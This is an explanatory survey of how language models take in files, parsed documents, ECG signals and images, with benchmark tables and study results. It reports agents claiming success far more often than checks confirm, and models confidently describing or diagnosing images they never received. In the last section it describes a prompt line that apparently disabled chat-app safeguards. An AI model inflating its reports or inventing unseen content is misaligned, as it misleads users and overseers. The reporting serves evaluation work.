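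Bryan noticed the problem several documents later, when a review left out the second half of a text that other models had called especially interesting. The assistant acknowledged that the earlier documents had also been incomplete, and gave a limit of about 46,666 characters. Truncation affected uploaded files and files fetched from a web address, but text pasted into the chat arrived in full. Bryan also found that several models did not read files with unfamiliar extensions until the files were renamed to end in .txt.

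Both are reports by single users about one version of a product, so they can't show how often such failures happen. The exact limit Bryan reports comes from the assistant itself, so it is less reliable than the observation that the end of the document was missing.

Bryan recommends asking the model a question whose answer appears only at the end of the document. This is a quick way to catch truncation, but not missing comments or images. It can also give false reassurance if the system searches the file and gives the model only the passages that match each question. Such a system would find the answer at the end even though the model never received most of the document.

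Companies could make these checks less necessary by documenting what their software extracts, cuts off or ignores. Anthropic does some of this in its guides to image input. But users can't tell from a general guide whether a particular file arrived. The system that opens the file can measure its length and how much of it was passed on, so it could display "45,000 of 243,000 characters read" next to the answer.

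### How good document parsers are

A document parser converts a page into structured text, usually with marks for headings, tables and formulas. Some parsers are pipelines. For example, Docling, an open-source toolkit from IBM, uses separate models to find the parts of a page and to reconstruct tables, then assembles the results. Errors accumulate in a pipeline because if an early step cuts off the edge of a table, a later step can't easily recover it. In end-to-end parsers, a single vision-language model takes in the page image and writes out the whole text.

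Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *olmOCR*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 260,000 varied pages, including poor scans and handwriting. It can convert a million pages for about $190. Their main aim was to turn PDFs into training data for language models. At this scale, even a rare parsing error can appear many times in the training data.

The most widely used test for parsers is *OmniDocBench* (2024). Its current version, 1.6, has 1,651 pages of 10 types, from textbooks to newspapers. It measures text errors by the edit distance, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the text. If *E* is this distance, and *F* and *T* are the scores out of 100 for formulas and tables, the overall score is

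(100 × (1 − *E*) + *F* + *T*) / 3.

For OvisOCR2, *E* is 0.025, *F* is 97.53 and *T* is 94.76, which gives about 96.6.

Its developers also report results on PureDocBench, which generates its pages from web code, so the correct text is known exactly. Each page comes in a clean version and a more realistic one, such as a phone photograph or a photocopy. The following scores are from July 2026:

| Parser | OmniDocBench 1.6 | Reading-order error | PureDocBench, clean | PureDocBench, realistic |
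|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvisOCR2 | 96.58 | 0.111 | 81.55 | 66.56 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 95.75 | 0.120 | 75.87 | 62.56 |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 90.25 | 0.144 | 55.53 | 43.60 |
| olmOCR | 85.74 | 0.216 | 62.56 | 47.30 |

OvisOCR2 has only 0.8 billion parameters, yet it beat much larger general models on OmniDocBench, including Gemini 3 Pro (92.91) and GPT-5.2 (86.59). On PureDocBench's realistic pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 71.98. The much lower scores on PureDocBench suggest that scores above 95 on OmniDocBench don't mean the problem is nearly solved. Neither comparison includes Docling. SmolDocling, a small end-to-end model related to it, did badly on an earlier version of OmniDocBench. Its overall edit distance on English pages was 0.493, compared with 0.326 for olmOCR (lower is better).

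The overall OmniDocBench score doesn't include reading order, which is measured separately. A buyer who compares only overall scores would miss the kind of error in the leaflet example. Parsers also leave out content. On a set of pages with complex tables, which the OvisOCR2 developers collected themselves, their parser omitted 8% of the tables and four competitors omitted 13–17%.

Edit distance also weights all characters equally. If a parser turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg" on a page of 3,000 characters, it still gets 99.97% of the characters right. Another test, olmOCR-Bench, instead checks simple facts about each page, which, according to *Infinity Parser* (2025), makes it better at catching errors that change the meaning. It has over 7,000 of these pass-or-fail checks on 1,400 pages, according to the *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026). Poznanski and colleagues used similar checks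 as a training signal for their successor model, *olmOCR 2* (2025).

Most parsing benchmarks still use single pages, as *OCR in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, so they are poor tests of how well parsers handle tables or sentences that continue onto the next page. The same survey notes that plain text output generally doesn't record where on the page each passage appeared. A reader who doubts a number then has to search the original for it.

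### Errors that read well

When an older OCR program can't make out a word, it often produces something like "tab1et", which a reader or a spelling checker will notice. An end-to-end parser is a language model that generates the page one token at a time, so when the picture is unclear, it tends to fill in a word that fits the sentence. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella et al., 2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, distinguishes recognition errors, such as reading a faded *e* as a *c*, from hallucinations, which are plausible words with no visual evidence on the page.

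The parser can replace even legible words. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* with 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean. They altered about 5% of the characters before creating clean page images, so the correct output was the misspelled text. In one version, they shuffled the inner letters of some words, turning "standard" into "sdanartd".

On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of two traditional OCR programs by at most 0.7 percentage points. The increase was up to 3.4 points for parsers based on vision-language models and up to 6.9 points for general vision-language models. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception among the general models, with an increase of at most 0.2 points.

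The olmOCR-2 parser got 4.8% of the shuffled words wrong. In 59% of these cases it wrote the original word, so it silently corrected roughly 3% of all shuffled words. Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, got 0.7% wrong and never restored the original. Shuffling some words on a page also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on the unaltered words from 0.4% to 2.9%.

Lee and colleagues then examined the internal workings of Qwen3-VL-4B while it read a single highlighted word. The model gave more attention to that part of the image when the word's letters were shuffled, so it had detected the change. Whether it restored the original word depended on how far the shuffling had changed its internal numbers. It corrected up to 10% of shuffled words with four to six letters but none with eight or more, and it never turned random letters back into the original word.

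Users often want typos corrected, but correction is harmful in a legal exhibit or a historical edition, and dangerous when the unusual spelling was right, as with a rare surname or a drug whose name resembles a more common one. These pages were artificial, with clear print and deliberate errors, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary scans. But *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud et al., 2026) found similar behaviour on real pages. It compared five vision-language models with traditional OCR on printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, and the models could produce fluent text that wasn't on the page.

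The contrast with older software is only partial. Karamolegkou and colleagues also found endless repetitions and text in the wrong script, which are easy to spot. When a traditional program reads a 3 as an 8, readers can catch the mistake only by checking the page.

### Page images as a compact form of text

Some researchers want to convert text into images even when the text is already available. If the images take a tenth as many tokens as the text, a transformer needs about a hundredth as many comparisons between tokens. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) tested the idea in *DeepSeek-OCR*.

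A picture of a text can take fewer tokens than the text itself, because an image token can stand for several words at once. A text token is one of about 129,000 entries in DeepSeek's vocabulary, whereas an image token is a long list of numbers that can take almost any values. The DeepSeek-OCR encoder cuts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 tokens. Smaller images take 64 or 100 tokens. A language model then generates a reconstruction of the original text from these tokens.

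Wei and colleagues tested this on 100 English pages. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens on the page divided by the number of image tokens:

| Text tokens on the page | Precision with 64 image tokens | Precision with 100 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 96.5% (10.5× compression) | 98.5% (6.7×) |
| 900–1,000 | 85.9% (15.1×) | 96.8% (9.7×) |
| 1,200–1,300 | 59.1% (19.7×) | 87.1% (12.6×) |

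They summarise this as 97% precision at up to tenfold compression and about 60% at twentyfold, though the twentyfold figure comes from only four pages. They suggest that an assistant could store old parts of a conversation as images and gradually shrink them, so that they fade like human memories. They acknowledge that transcription tests alone can't fully validate the idea.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* that much of this precision comes from guessing. They replaced the words on the pages with random letters, which can't be guessed from context. DeepSeek-OCR's precision fell from 88% to 20% with 64 image tokens, and from 95% to 42% with 100. The precision of PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional pipeline, fell only from 94% to 90%. When they only shuffled the letters of "repeated" in an ordinary sentence, DeepSeek-OCR wrote "expected", which was neither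 the shuffled letters on the page nor the original word.

The experiment shows that DeepSeek-OCR relies on context, but it doesn't isolate the effect of compression. Random letters probably take more text tokens than ordinary words, so the model would have had to recover more text tokens from the same number of image tokens. Qwen2.5-VL also fell, from 98% to 47%, even though it uses far more image tokens. Relying on context is less of a problem for ordinary prose than for serial numbers or passwords, where every character matters.

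The question-answering results in the same paper are weaker evidence against compression. DeepSeek-OCR answered only about 20% of multiple-choice questions about the pages correctly, where guessing would give 25%. But it scored just 27.7% when it received the full text, so it was bad at answering questions even without compression. Its developers had trained it mainly to transcribe, and they note that it isn't a chatbot.

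Liang and colleagues also put increasingly long stories into a single image, and all versions of the model failed completely between 8,000 and 10,500 text tokens. Its developers had trained it on sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, which may partly explain the failure. But errors appeared in much shorter stories. With 256 image tokens, the transcript was almost perfect at 2,500 text tokens, but at 3,000 a story about an old phonograph began with an invented sentence about the growth of the internet. These lengths amount to about 10 and 12 text tokens per image token, close to the limit Wei and colleagues had found.

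More cautious versions of the idea compress less. *Glyph* (2025) reports three- to fourfold compression with results competitive with text models of similar size, but its method still has trouble with long random identifiers. An assistant that stored old messages as images could remember that the user had placed an order and still give the wrong order number. The method's accuracy also depends on how the text is laid out in the image. Even when a model can transcribe text accurately, it may not be able to use what it has read. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) cites tests in which vision-language models struggled to connect distant parts of a long text supplied as images.

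## How models are given heart traces and other measurements

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the limbs and chest. The standard recording has 12 traces, called leads, which show the same heartbeats from different angles. A normal beat appears as a small wave, then a tall, narrow spike called the QRS complex, then a broader wave. The QRS complex normally lasts less than 0.12 seconds. Doctors look at the timing and height of these features.

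A 12-lead heart trace sampled 500 times a second produces 60,000 numbers in ten seconds (12 × 10 × 500). Measurements over time like these are called a time series, and most language models have no input designed for them. *MMTA* (2026) notes that even the models it cites with encoders for images, audio and video have none for time series. Developers can write the numbers out as text, plot them and give the model the image, or train an encoder for them.

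### Writing the numbers as text

At two to four tokens per number, the recording takes 120,000 to 240,000 tokens, about as many as a long novel. Some current models accept inputs this long, but processing them is expensive. Each number can also take more tokens than this. *OpenTSLM* (2025), which tested all three methods, reports that a ten-second ECG with only 100 samples a second took 80,000 tokens, or 6.7 per number. At that rate, the recording with 500 samples a second would take 400,000.

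Writing the numbers as text worked surprisingly well for shorter series. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) had language models forecast a series by continuing a list of numbers. Because GPT-3's tokenizer cuts numbers into uneven pieces, they put spaces between the digits to give each one its own token. They also dropped the decimal points and separated the values with commas, so with two decimal places, 0.123 and 12.3 became "1 2 , 1 2 3 0". They then generated about 20 continuations and used the median at each step as the forecast.

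GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 were not trained to forecast, yet this method had the lowest or second-lowest average error on each of three collections of series, ahead of many models built for forecasting. But the format had to suit the tokenizer. The spaces that helped GPT-3 made LLaMA-2's forecasts worse, because LLaMA-2 already splits numbers into single digits. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3, which Gruver and colleagues attribute partly to its tokenizer.

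A more recent approach makes the text much shorter. Dorukbaşı and Türker (2026), in *Compact and Decodable Electrocardiogram Text for Large Language Models*, fit a ten-second ECG with 100 samples a second into at most 4,080 tokens. Their program first leaves out four leads that it can calculate from two others. For example,

III = II − I.

It then keeps only the points it needs to redraw each curve with straight lines, allowing the smallest error around the QRS complex. Each remaining voltage becomes one of 26 lowercase letters, and capital letters give the number of samples until the next point. In one example, a lead starts at 0.025 millivolts, which becomes "n", followed by "J" for a gap of ten samples. The decoder turns "n" back into 0.018 millivolts, so it recovers the exact timing of each point but only an approximate voltage.

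To measure how much diagnostic information survives, they trained the same type of numerical classifier on the original signals and on the decoded ones. They scored it by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.9167 on the original signals and 0.9157 on the decoded ones. They acknowledge that this isn't a final test, because they had already used the test recordings while developing the method. They also didn't test a language model, so nobody knows yet whether one can make good use of the letters.

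If a recording is too long, the new program in the same paper encodes it again with less detail, and stops with an error if the result still doesn't fit. An earlier letter code, ECG-aBcDe, cuts its input off at 4,096 tokens, so the end of a long recording can be lost without warning.

### Drawing a plot

A plot needs far fewer tokens than digits do. The largest image that newer Claude models accept takes 4,784 tokens, 25 to 50 times fewer than the 120,000 to 240,000 above. Such an image can be 2,576 pixels wide and 1,456 high. If software stacks the 12 leads vertically, each lead gets a strip 121 pixels high, and a QRS complex of 0.1 seconds is about 26 pixels wide. If each strip covers 4 millivolts, one pixel stands for about 0.03 millivolts. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, the QRS complex would be only 3 pixels wide, and one pixel would stand for 0.14 millivolts.

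Plots can also hide the size of a signal. Many plotting programs stretch the vertical axis to fit the data, which makes a weak heartbeat look like a strong one. To tell them apart, the model has to read the small numbers along the axis correctly and use them. Paper ECGs avoid this with a fixed-scale grid.

A hospital that has only a printed heart trace (ECG) may have to give the model an image of it. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) reports that PULSE, a model trained on images of printed ECGs, did better than general models on the ECGBench benchmark.

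### Training an encoder

The third method copies the design of vision-language models. *ECG-LLM* (2026) explicitly follows LLaVA, with an ECG encoder in place of the image encoder. OpenTSLM, a family of models that take time series, cuts each trace into short patches and turns them into embeddings for a Llama or Gemma language model. One version puts the embeddings between the words of the prompt, as LLaVA does, and the other uses cross-attention, as Flamingo does.

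*OpenTSLM* compared the three methods on questions about ten-second ECGs:

| Input | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | GPT-4o | 28.8% |
| Digits | Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | Ran out of memory |
| Plot | GPT-4o | 33.3% |
| Plot | Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned | 38.1% |
| Encoder, embeddings in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% |
| Encoder, cross-attention | Llama 3.2 3B | 46.3% |

GPT-4o had no training for this task, so its scores are weak evidence of which input is best. Among the trained models, the encoder version with cross-attention did best, but the model given a plot did better than the other encoder version, so an encoder is not automatically better than a plot.

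OpenTSLM's advantage over models trained on digits was largest for longer series. In recognising an activity from 2.56 seconds of motion data (384 numbers), the best OpenTSLM model had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, of 65.4, compared with 60.4 for the best model trained on digits. In identifying the stage of sleep from 30 seconds of brain activity (3,000 numbers), the best scores were 69.9 for OpenTSLM and 9.1 for models trained on digits. The tasks also differ in other ways, so length may not be the whole explanation.

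Five cardiologists reviewed 84 of the best model's answers about ECGs and found 92.9% of the interpretations at least partly correct. They rated its use of the patient's background positively in 85.1% of assessments, but rated its recognition of ECG patterns positively in only 65.5%. The model received the background as text, so it did best on the part that didn't depend on the encoder.

The training data may also make these models overconfident. GPT-4o wrote the example explanations from plots, and its prompt included the correct answer and an instruction never to express uncertainty. Since GPT-4o answered only a third of the ECG questions correctly from plots, some of its explanations probably cite evidence that isn't in the trace. Only the few questions with "not sure" as the correct answer give the models practice in saying that a recording is too noisy or incomplete to interpret.

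In *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025), Google used an encoder for data from watches and fitness trackers. It trained the models on 59.7 million hours of recordings from more than 103,000 people. Each day of data has 26 measurements per minute, which would take over 200,000 tokens as text. Such data don't come with captions, so software wrote captions from templates, describing averages, trends, and any recorded activities and sleep. The models then learned to match recordings to captions, as CLIP does with images, and to generate captions.

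The main test was to identify which of 20 activities was taking place. SensorLM had an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, which got the numbers as tables, scored 0.51 and 0.50, no better than guessing. But SensorLM had been trained on captions that named activities, and the two general models had no comparable training. SensorLM was also unreliable, with an average accuracy of 31% across the activities.

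*Signal, Image, or Symbolic* (Han, Duan and colleagues, 2025) compared raw signals, images and sequences of symbols as ECG input for language models. The symbols, a form of text, had the most statistically significant wins. This doesn't contradict the poor results with digits, because symbols can be much more compact than digits and the models were trained on them. Han had previously worked on ECG-Byte, a symbolic method that applies byte-pair encoding to ECGs, so it would be useful for another group to repeat the comparison.

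Some newer designs make the encoder more flexible. *ECG-R1* (2026) uses separate connectors for the signal and for an image of the ECG, so users can supply either alone. Earlier models that took both tended to be designed for inputs that included both. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) keeps the leads and the time steps separate inside the model, so it can pick out the lead and moment relevant to a question.

### What the language model adds

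The language model may not improve forecasts. Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, took three popular systems that pass an encoded series through a language model. They made three simpler versions of each, one with the language model removed, one with a single attention layer in its place, and one with a single transformer block in its place. They compared these versions with the originals on 13 datasets, including weather, electricity use and flu cases, using two measures of error.

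| System | Comparisons in which a simpler version did better |
|---|---|
| Time-LLM | 26 of 26 |
| CALF | 22 of 26 |
| OneFitsAll | 19 of 26 |

These counts somewhat favour the simpler versions, because each original was compared with three of them. Many of the differences were also small. But the simpler versions were much smaller and faster to train. Time-LLM has 6.6 billion parameters and took 50 hours to train on the weather data, while its simpler versions have about 0.2 million parameters and took about two minutes.

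Tan and colleagues also shuffled the input, which should hurt a model that relies on the order of events. Shuffling hurt the systems with and without a language model about equally, so the language model's training on sequences of words didn't seem to help. The language model also didn't help consistently when they trained on only 10% of the data. They tested only forecasting, and consider reasoning about time series in words a more promising use of language models.

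A plain numerical model is also enough for many diagnoses. The classifier that Dorukbaşı and Türker used scored over 0.91 without a language model. Training with captions doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues found that SensorLM was clearly better than encoders trained without language at learning to recognise activities from a few examples, but about as good at predicting high blood pressure and anxiety.

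A language model is more useful than a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of answers, when the questions aren't known in advance or the user wants an explanation. The ECG dataset in *OpenTSLM*, for example, contains 3,138 different questions, together with information about the patient. A system can also use a classifier to make the diagnosis and a language model to explain it.

### Assumptions hidden in preprocessing

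All of these models depend on software that prepares the signal first. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (2024) describes a typical case. The software converts every recording to 500 samples a second, weakens frequencies below 1 hertz and above 30 hertz, and filters out interference from power lines. A hospital that uses such a model has to prepare its recordings the same way. Several things can go wrong without changing the shape of the array:

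- **Sampling rate:** If the model expects 500 samples a second but gets 100, ten seconds look like two, and a heart rate of 60 beats a minute looks like 300. Software that pads short recordings with zeros would hide the difference in length.
- **Units:** A value in microvolts is 1,000 times as large as the same value in millivolts.
- **Lead order:** The model identifies a lead only by its row in the array, so it would take lead II for lead I if the file lists them in a different order.
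- **Filtering:** A filter against slow drift also weakens any real part of the signal that changes equally slowly.

Software can catch some of these mistakes by checking that III = II − I. Dorukbaşı and Türker found that the relations between the limb leads hold to within about 1.5 microvolts for almost every recording in a large public collection. If a file swaps leads I and II, the calculated lead III has the opposite sign to the recorded one. This check can't find swapped chest leads, because the equation doesn't include them, or wrong units, because the equation is true in any unit.

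Normalisation, which rescales the numbers to a standard range, can remove information even when everyone follows the same procedure. One common method is min-max scaling,

(*x* − min) / (max − min),

which turns the lowest value of a trace into 0 and the highest into 1. Take four points from the traces of two patients, where the second patient's voltages are a third of the first's:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 |
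|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A, millivolts | −0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Patient B, millivolts | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Patient A, scaled | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Patient B, scaled | 0 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.33 |

The scaled traces are identical, so no model can use them to tell the patients apart. An unusually tall QRS complex can signal thickened heart muscle, and an unusually low one can signal fluid around the heart. Scaling each lead separately also removes the differences in size between leads. If someone bumps an electrode and a single sample jumps to 14.7 millivolts, patient A's scaled peak shrinks from 1 to 0.12.

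Developers could instead shift and scale every recording by the same fixed numbers, which preserves differences in size between recordings. But *Investigating Deep Learning Benchmarks for Electrocardiography Signal Processing* (2022) advises against this for ECGs. The OpenTSLM developers scale each trace but add its original mean, standard deviation and time scale to the prompt as text. In principle, this restores the lost information about size, if the units are right and the model uses the text.

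*Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023) measured how much preprocessing choices matter, using three ECG datasets and three classifiers. Min-max scaling was slightly harmful overall, and filtering made no measurable difference. Recordings with 50 samples a second gave results comparable to those with 500. However, an overall score can hide a larger loss on the few diagnoses that depend on the height of the waves in the trace. The study also did not test what happens when data is prepared one way in training and another way in use. The image experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which used wrong value ranges and swapped channels, come closer to testing that.

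### Converters written by AI agents

An AI agent can write its own converter for a file format, without waiting for a developer to support it. Suppose an agent is given an ECG file in an unfamiliar format. It reads the start of the file, finds a header that describes the contents, and writes a program to extract the leads. It could then add code that counts the QRS complexes and prints "72 beats per minute". The language model receives only this short result, not the 60,000 numbers in the recording. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) points out that other software can reuse the agent's conversion code.

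The agent can also make unstated assumptions about the data that are wrong. If the file stores voltages as whole numbers, with 200 units to a millivolt, a stored value of 300 means 1.5 millivolts. An agent that overlooks the header and assumes the values are in microvolts will write a program that reports 0.3 millivolts. The program runs without an error, but the patient's signal appears unusually weak.

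Agents do quite well when the task is clearly specified. In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026), five language models wrote code to prepare records of how people had worked through a computer-based test. The researchers compared the results cell by cell with those of their own code. Most models produced working code with over 99% accuracy. Qwen 3.5-27B wrote an R program that couldn't save any output and a Python program that ran but produced an incorrect file.

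Results are less consistent in more complex work. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) had agents inspect particle-physics files, convert them and select the relevant data, and found that some models did this much more reliably than others.

An agent's own report of success is weak evidence. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) compared such reports with manual checks. With one language model, the simplest agent reported success in 98% of cases, but the researchers could confirm only 6%. The best agent design had an average confirmed success rate of 79%. The tasks involved running software-analysis tools, so the numbers may not apply to reading measurements.

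*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) more thoroughly tests agents that convert data from neuroscience experiments. It compares the statistics of the agent's converted data with those of data converted by an expert's code, and checks whether a decoder, a program that makes predictions from the data, is equally accurate on both. It also reviews every decision about loading, filtering and aligning the data, and accepts a choice that differs from the expert's if the agent can justify it equally well. A wrong unit would show up in the statistics, but a badly chosen filter might be noticed only in the review.

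### A shared interface for instruments

Agents would have to guess less if instruments supplied their own descriptions. This is part of the idea behind the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which works with any company's models and any device that has a programming interface. Anthropic has opened MHS to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers as a research preview, which began on 27 August 2026, according to Forlini (2026) in Fortune.

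Each device gets a driver, software that translates between the computer and the hardware. All drivers use the same simple commands, such as "read" to get a temperature and "write" to set one. People can add information that the code doesn't contain, such as the weight of a robot arm, by typing it in ordinary language or letting an agent interview them. From this, the driver generates a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The file could also include the units and the sampling rate, so the agent wouldn't have to work them out from the data. But if someone enters a wrong value, every agent that relies on the file will have the wrong value too.

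Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect a laboratory's devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent used instruments connected to three computers with incompatible interfaces to run experiments on the effects of different doses, about three times faster than before. The quantum computing company QuEra had an agent develop a controller for a laser that has to stay at a precise frequency. When the laser drifts, the controller restores the frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. These are early results from Anthropic's partners, and they measure speed and control, not how often an agent misinterprets a reading.

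A standard format also doesn't guarantee that a measurement is valid. When researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used MHS to measure protein in samples, foam in some of them caused errors. The researchers had to help Claude identify the problem as physical rather than a software bug.

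## When models answer about images and files they never received

A model can receive a question about an image without the image itself, because the upload failed, the user forgot to attach it, or a program dropped it on the way to the model. The right response is abstention, which means declining to answer because the input doesn't support an answer. Here the model only has to say that it has no image. Many models instead describe the missing image, and *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls such a description a mirage if it comes without any sign of doubt.

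They distinguish mirages, in which a model invents a whole image, from ordinary hallucinations, in which it adds false details to something real, such as an extra person in a photograph it received. Mirages resemble the sentences that Whisper invents during silence, and the confident answers about unread Word comments and a truncated file. Mirages are easier to study than these other cases because researchers can leave out the image and know that every visual detail in the answer is made up.

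### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University wrote 200 questions about images and sent them as text only to models from 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The set, Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, licence plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The only instruction was "Answer based on the image", which the researchers added to questions that could also make sense without an image, such as what phase the moon is in.

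On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro reported 98 people in a crowd and gave a car's licence plate as BYR 3342, from Texas. GPT-5 wrote a chest X-ray report under the usual headings and noted no abnormalities. Models often invented different answers to the same question. Asked about a tissue sample, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Asked to identify an object in the sky, one model answered Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon.

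The researchers counted mirages by having GPT-5 check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other answer counted as a mirage, so the count could include evasive or irrelevant answers. The rates for single categories are also rough, because each category has only ten questions and one answer changes a model's rate by 10 percentage points.

Developers who test models on images often tell them to base their statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction to Phantom-0, mirages became more common, and most of the models produced them 90–100% of the time.

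Mirages were less common in the companies' own chat apps than in the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps have additional safeguards. But these safeguards seemed to stop working when the prompt included the line "Number of attachments: 1". The same line greatly increased the rate of mirages in the programming interfaces. Some software adds lines like this automatically. If it does so before an upload fails, the model receives a false statement that there is an image, with nothing to contradict it.

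### Invented diagnoses

Mirages can be dangerous in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe an image and give a final diagnosis, without attaching an image. They sent this request 200 times for each of five kinds of image (chest X-rays, brain scans, ECGs, tissue samples and moles), using a different random seed each time. The seed is a number that affects which token the software picks when several are likely.

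"Normal" and "no diagnosis", a category that included refusals and empty responses, were among the most common single results. But diseases taken together were clearly more common, and they included melanoma, other cancers and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. Someone whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could therefore be told that they have skin cancer.

These results don't show how often a model invents a diagnosis when a patient simply forgets to attach the photograph. Every prompt stated that there was one attachment and asked for a diagnosis, and both make an invented diagnosis more likely. The study also doesn't test why the diagnoses lean towards disease. One plausible reason is that detailed discussions of scans are usually about patients who were ill.

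An invented normal result can do as much harm. GPT-5's chest X-ray report would falsely reassure someone with pneumonia, who would then have less reason to ask for a second opinion.

### What the mirage score measures

Models can also do well on tests of image understanding without the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, once with the pictures or video frames and once without. They define the mirage score as

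accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

Each model's average score was between 70% and 80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

This measure exaggerates how much a model can work out from the text, because it ignores lucky guesses. Suppose a test has four options per question, and a model gets 50% right without images and 70% with them. The mirage score is 50/70, or 0.71. But random guessing would already give 25%. If *c* is the accuracy from guessing, *A*₀ the accuracy without images and *A*₁ the accuracy with them, a fairer measure is

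(*A*₀ − *c*) / (*A*₁ − *c*).

In the example this is 25/45, or 0.56.

The correction matters most for yes/no questions. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD consists of 430 yes/no questions about X-rays and other scans. A model that scored 70% with images and guessed at random without them would get a mirage score of 0.71. Some of the difference between medical and general benchmarks may therefore come from the form of the questions.

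The study gives enough numbers to correct the scores of three models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscope images, MedXpertQA-MM medicine in general, and MMMU-Pro 30 academic subjects. The last column assumes five options per question in the first two benchmarks and four in MMMU-Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
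| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
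| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Even after the correction, the models could get a substantial part of their scores from the text alone. This is especially striking for MMMU-Pro, which was meant to exclude questions that text-only models could answer.

The results don't fully support one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy gained by adding them. But Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% on MicroVQA without images and gained 36.7 points with them, and it scored 37.9% on MedXpertQA-MM without images and gained 39.9 points. The scores without images come from a later part of the study, so they may be from a separate run.

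### A text-only model that beat radiologists

To find out how well a model could answer questions about images from text alone, the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that can't take images. It came out about nine months before the benchmark, ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. ReXVQA has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. They trained the model on 100,000 of the public questions and answers, without the X-rays.

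On the benchmark's private test questions, this model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that referred to features of the X-rays, and the researchers couldn't distinguish some of these explanations from the reference ones.

The model had learned which answers tend to be correct in ReXVQA, given how the questions and options are worded, rather than how to diagnose anything from an X-ray. The radiologists presumably had no comparable practice with 100,000 questions from the same source. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require looking at X-rays, but it is weak evidence of how a multimodal model reaches its answers when it is given an X-ray.

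Another experiment suggests that models use patterns that are hard to find by hand. Benchmark creators often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without mentioning it. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when it was told the image was missing. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it scored higher without being told in 23, lower in 5 and the same in 2.

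The researchers think the model reasons cautiously from the question when it guesses openly, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as if it had an image. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro did better without images when the prompt named the benchmark, which suggests that it had learned something about that benchmark in training. But the comparison with guessing involved a single model, and the notice also asked it to write down its reasons. Another change in the prompt might have lowered its accuracy too. It is safer to conclude that asking a model to guess can miss questions it is able to answer without the image.

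### Removing the questions that don't need an image

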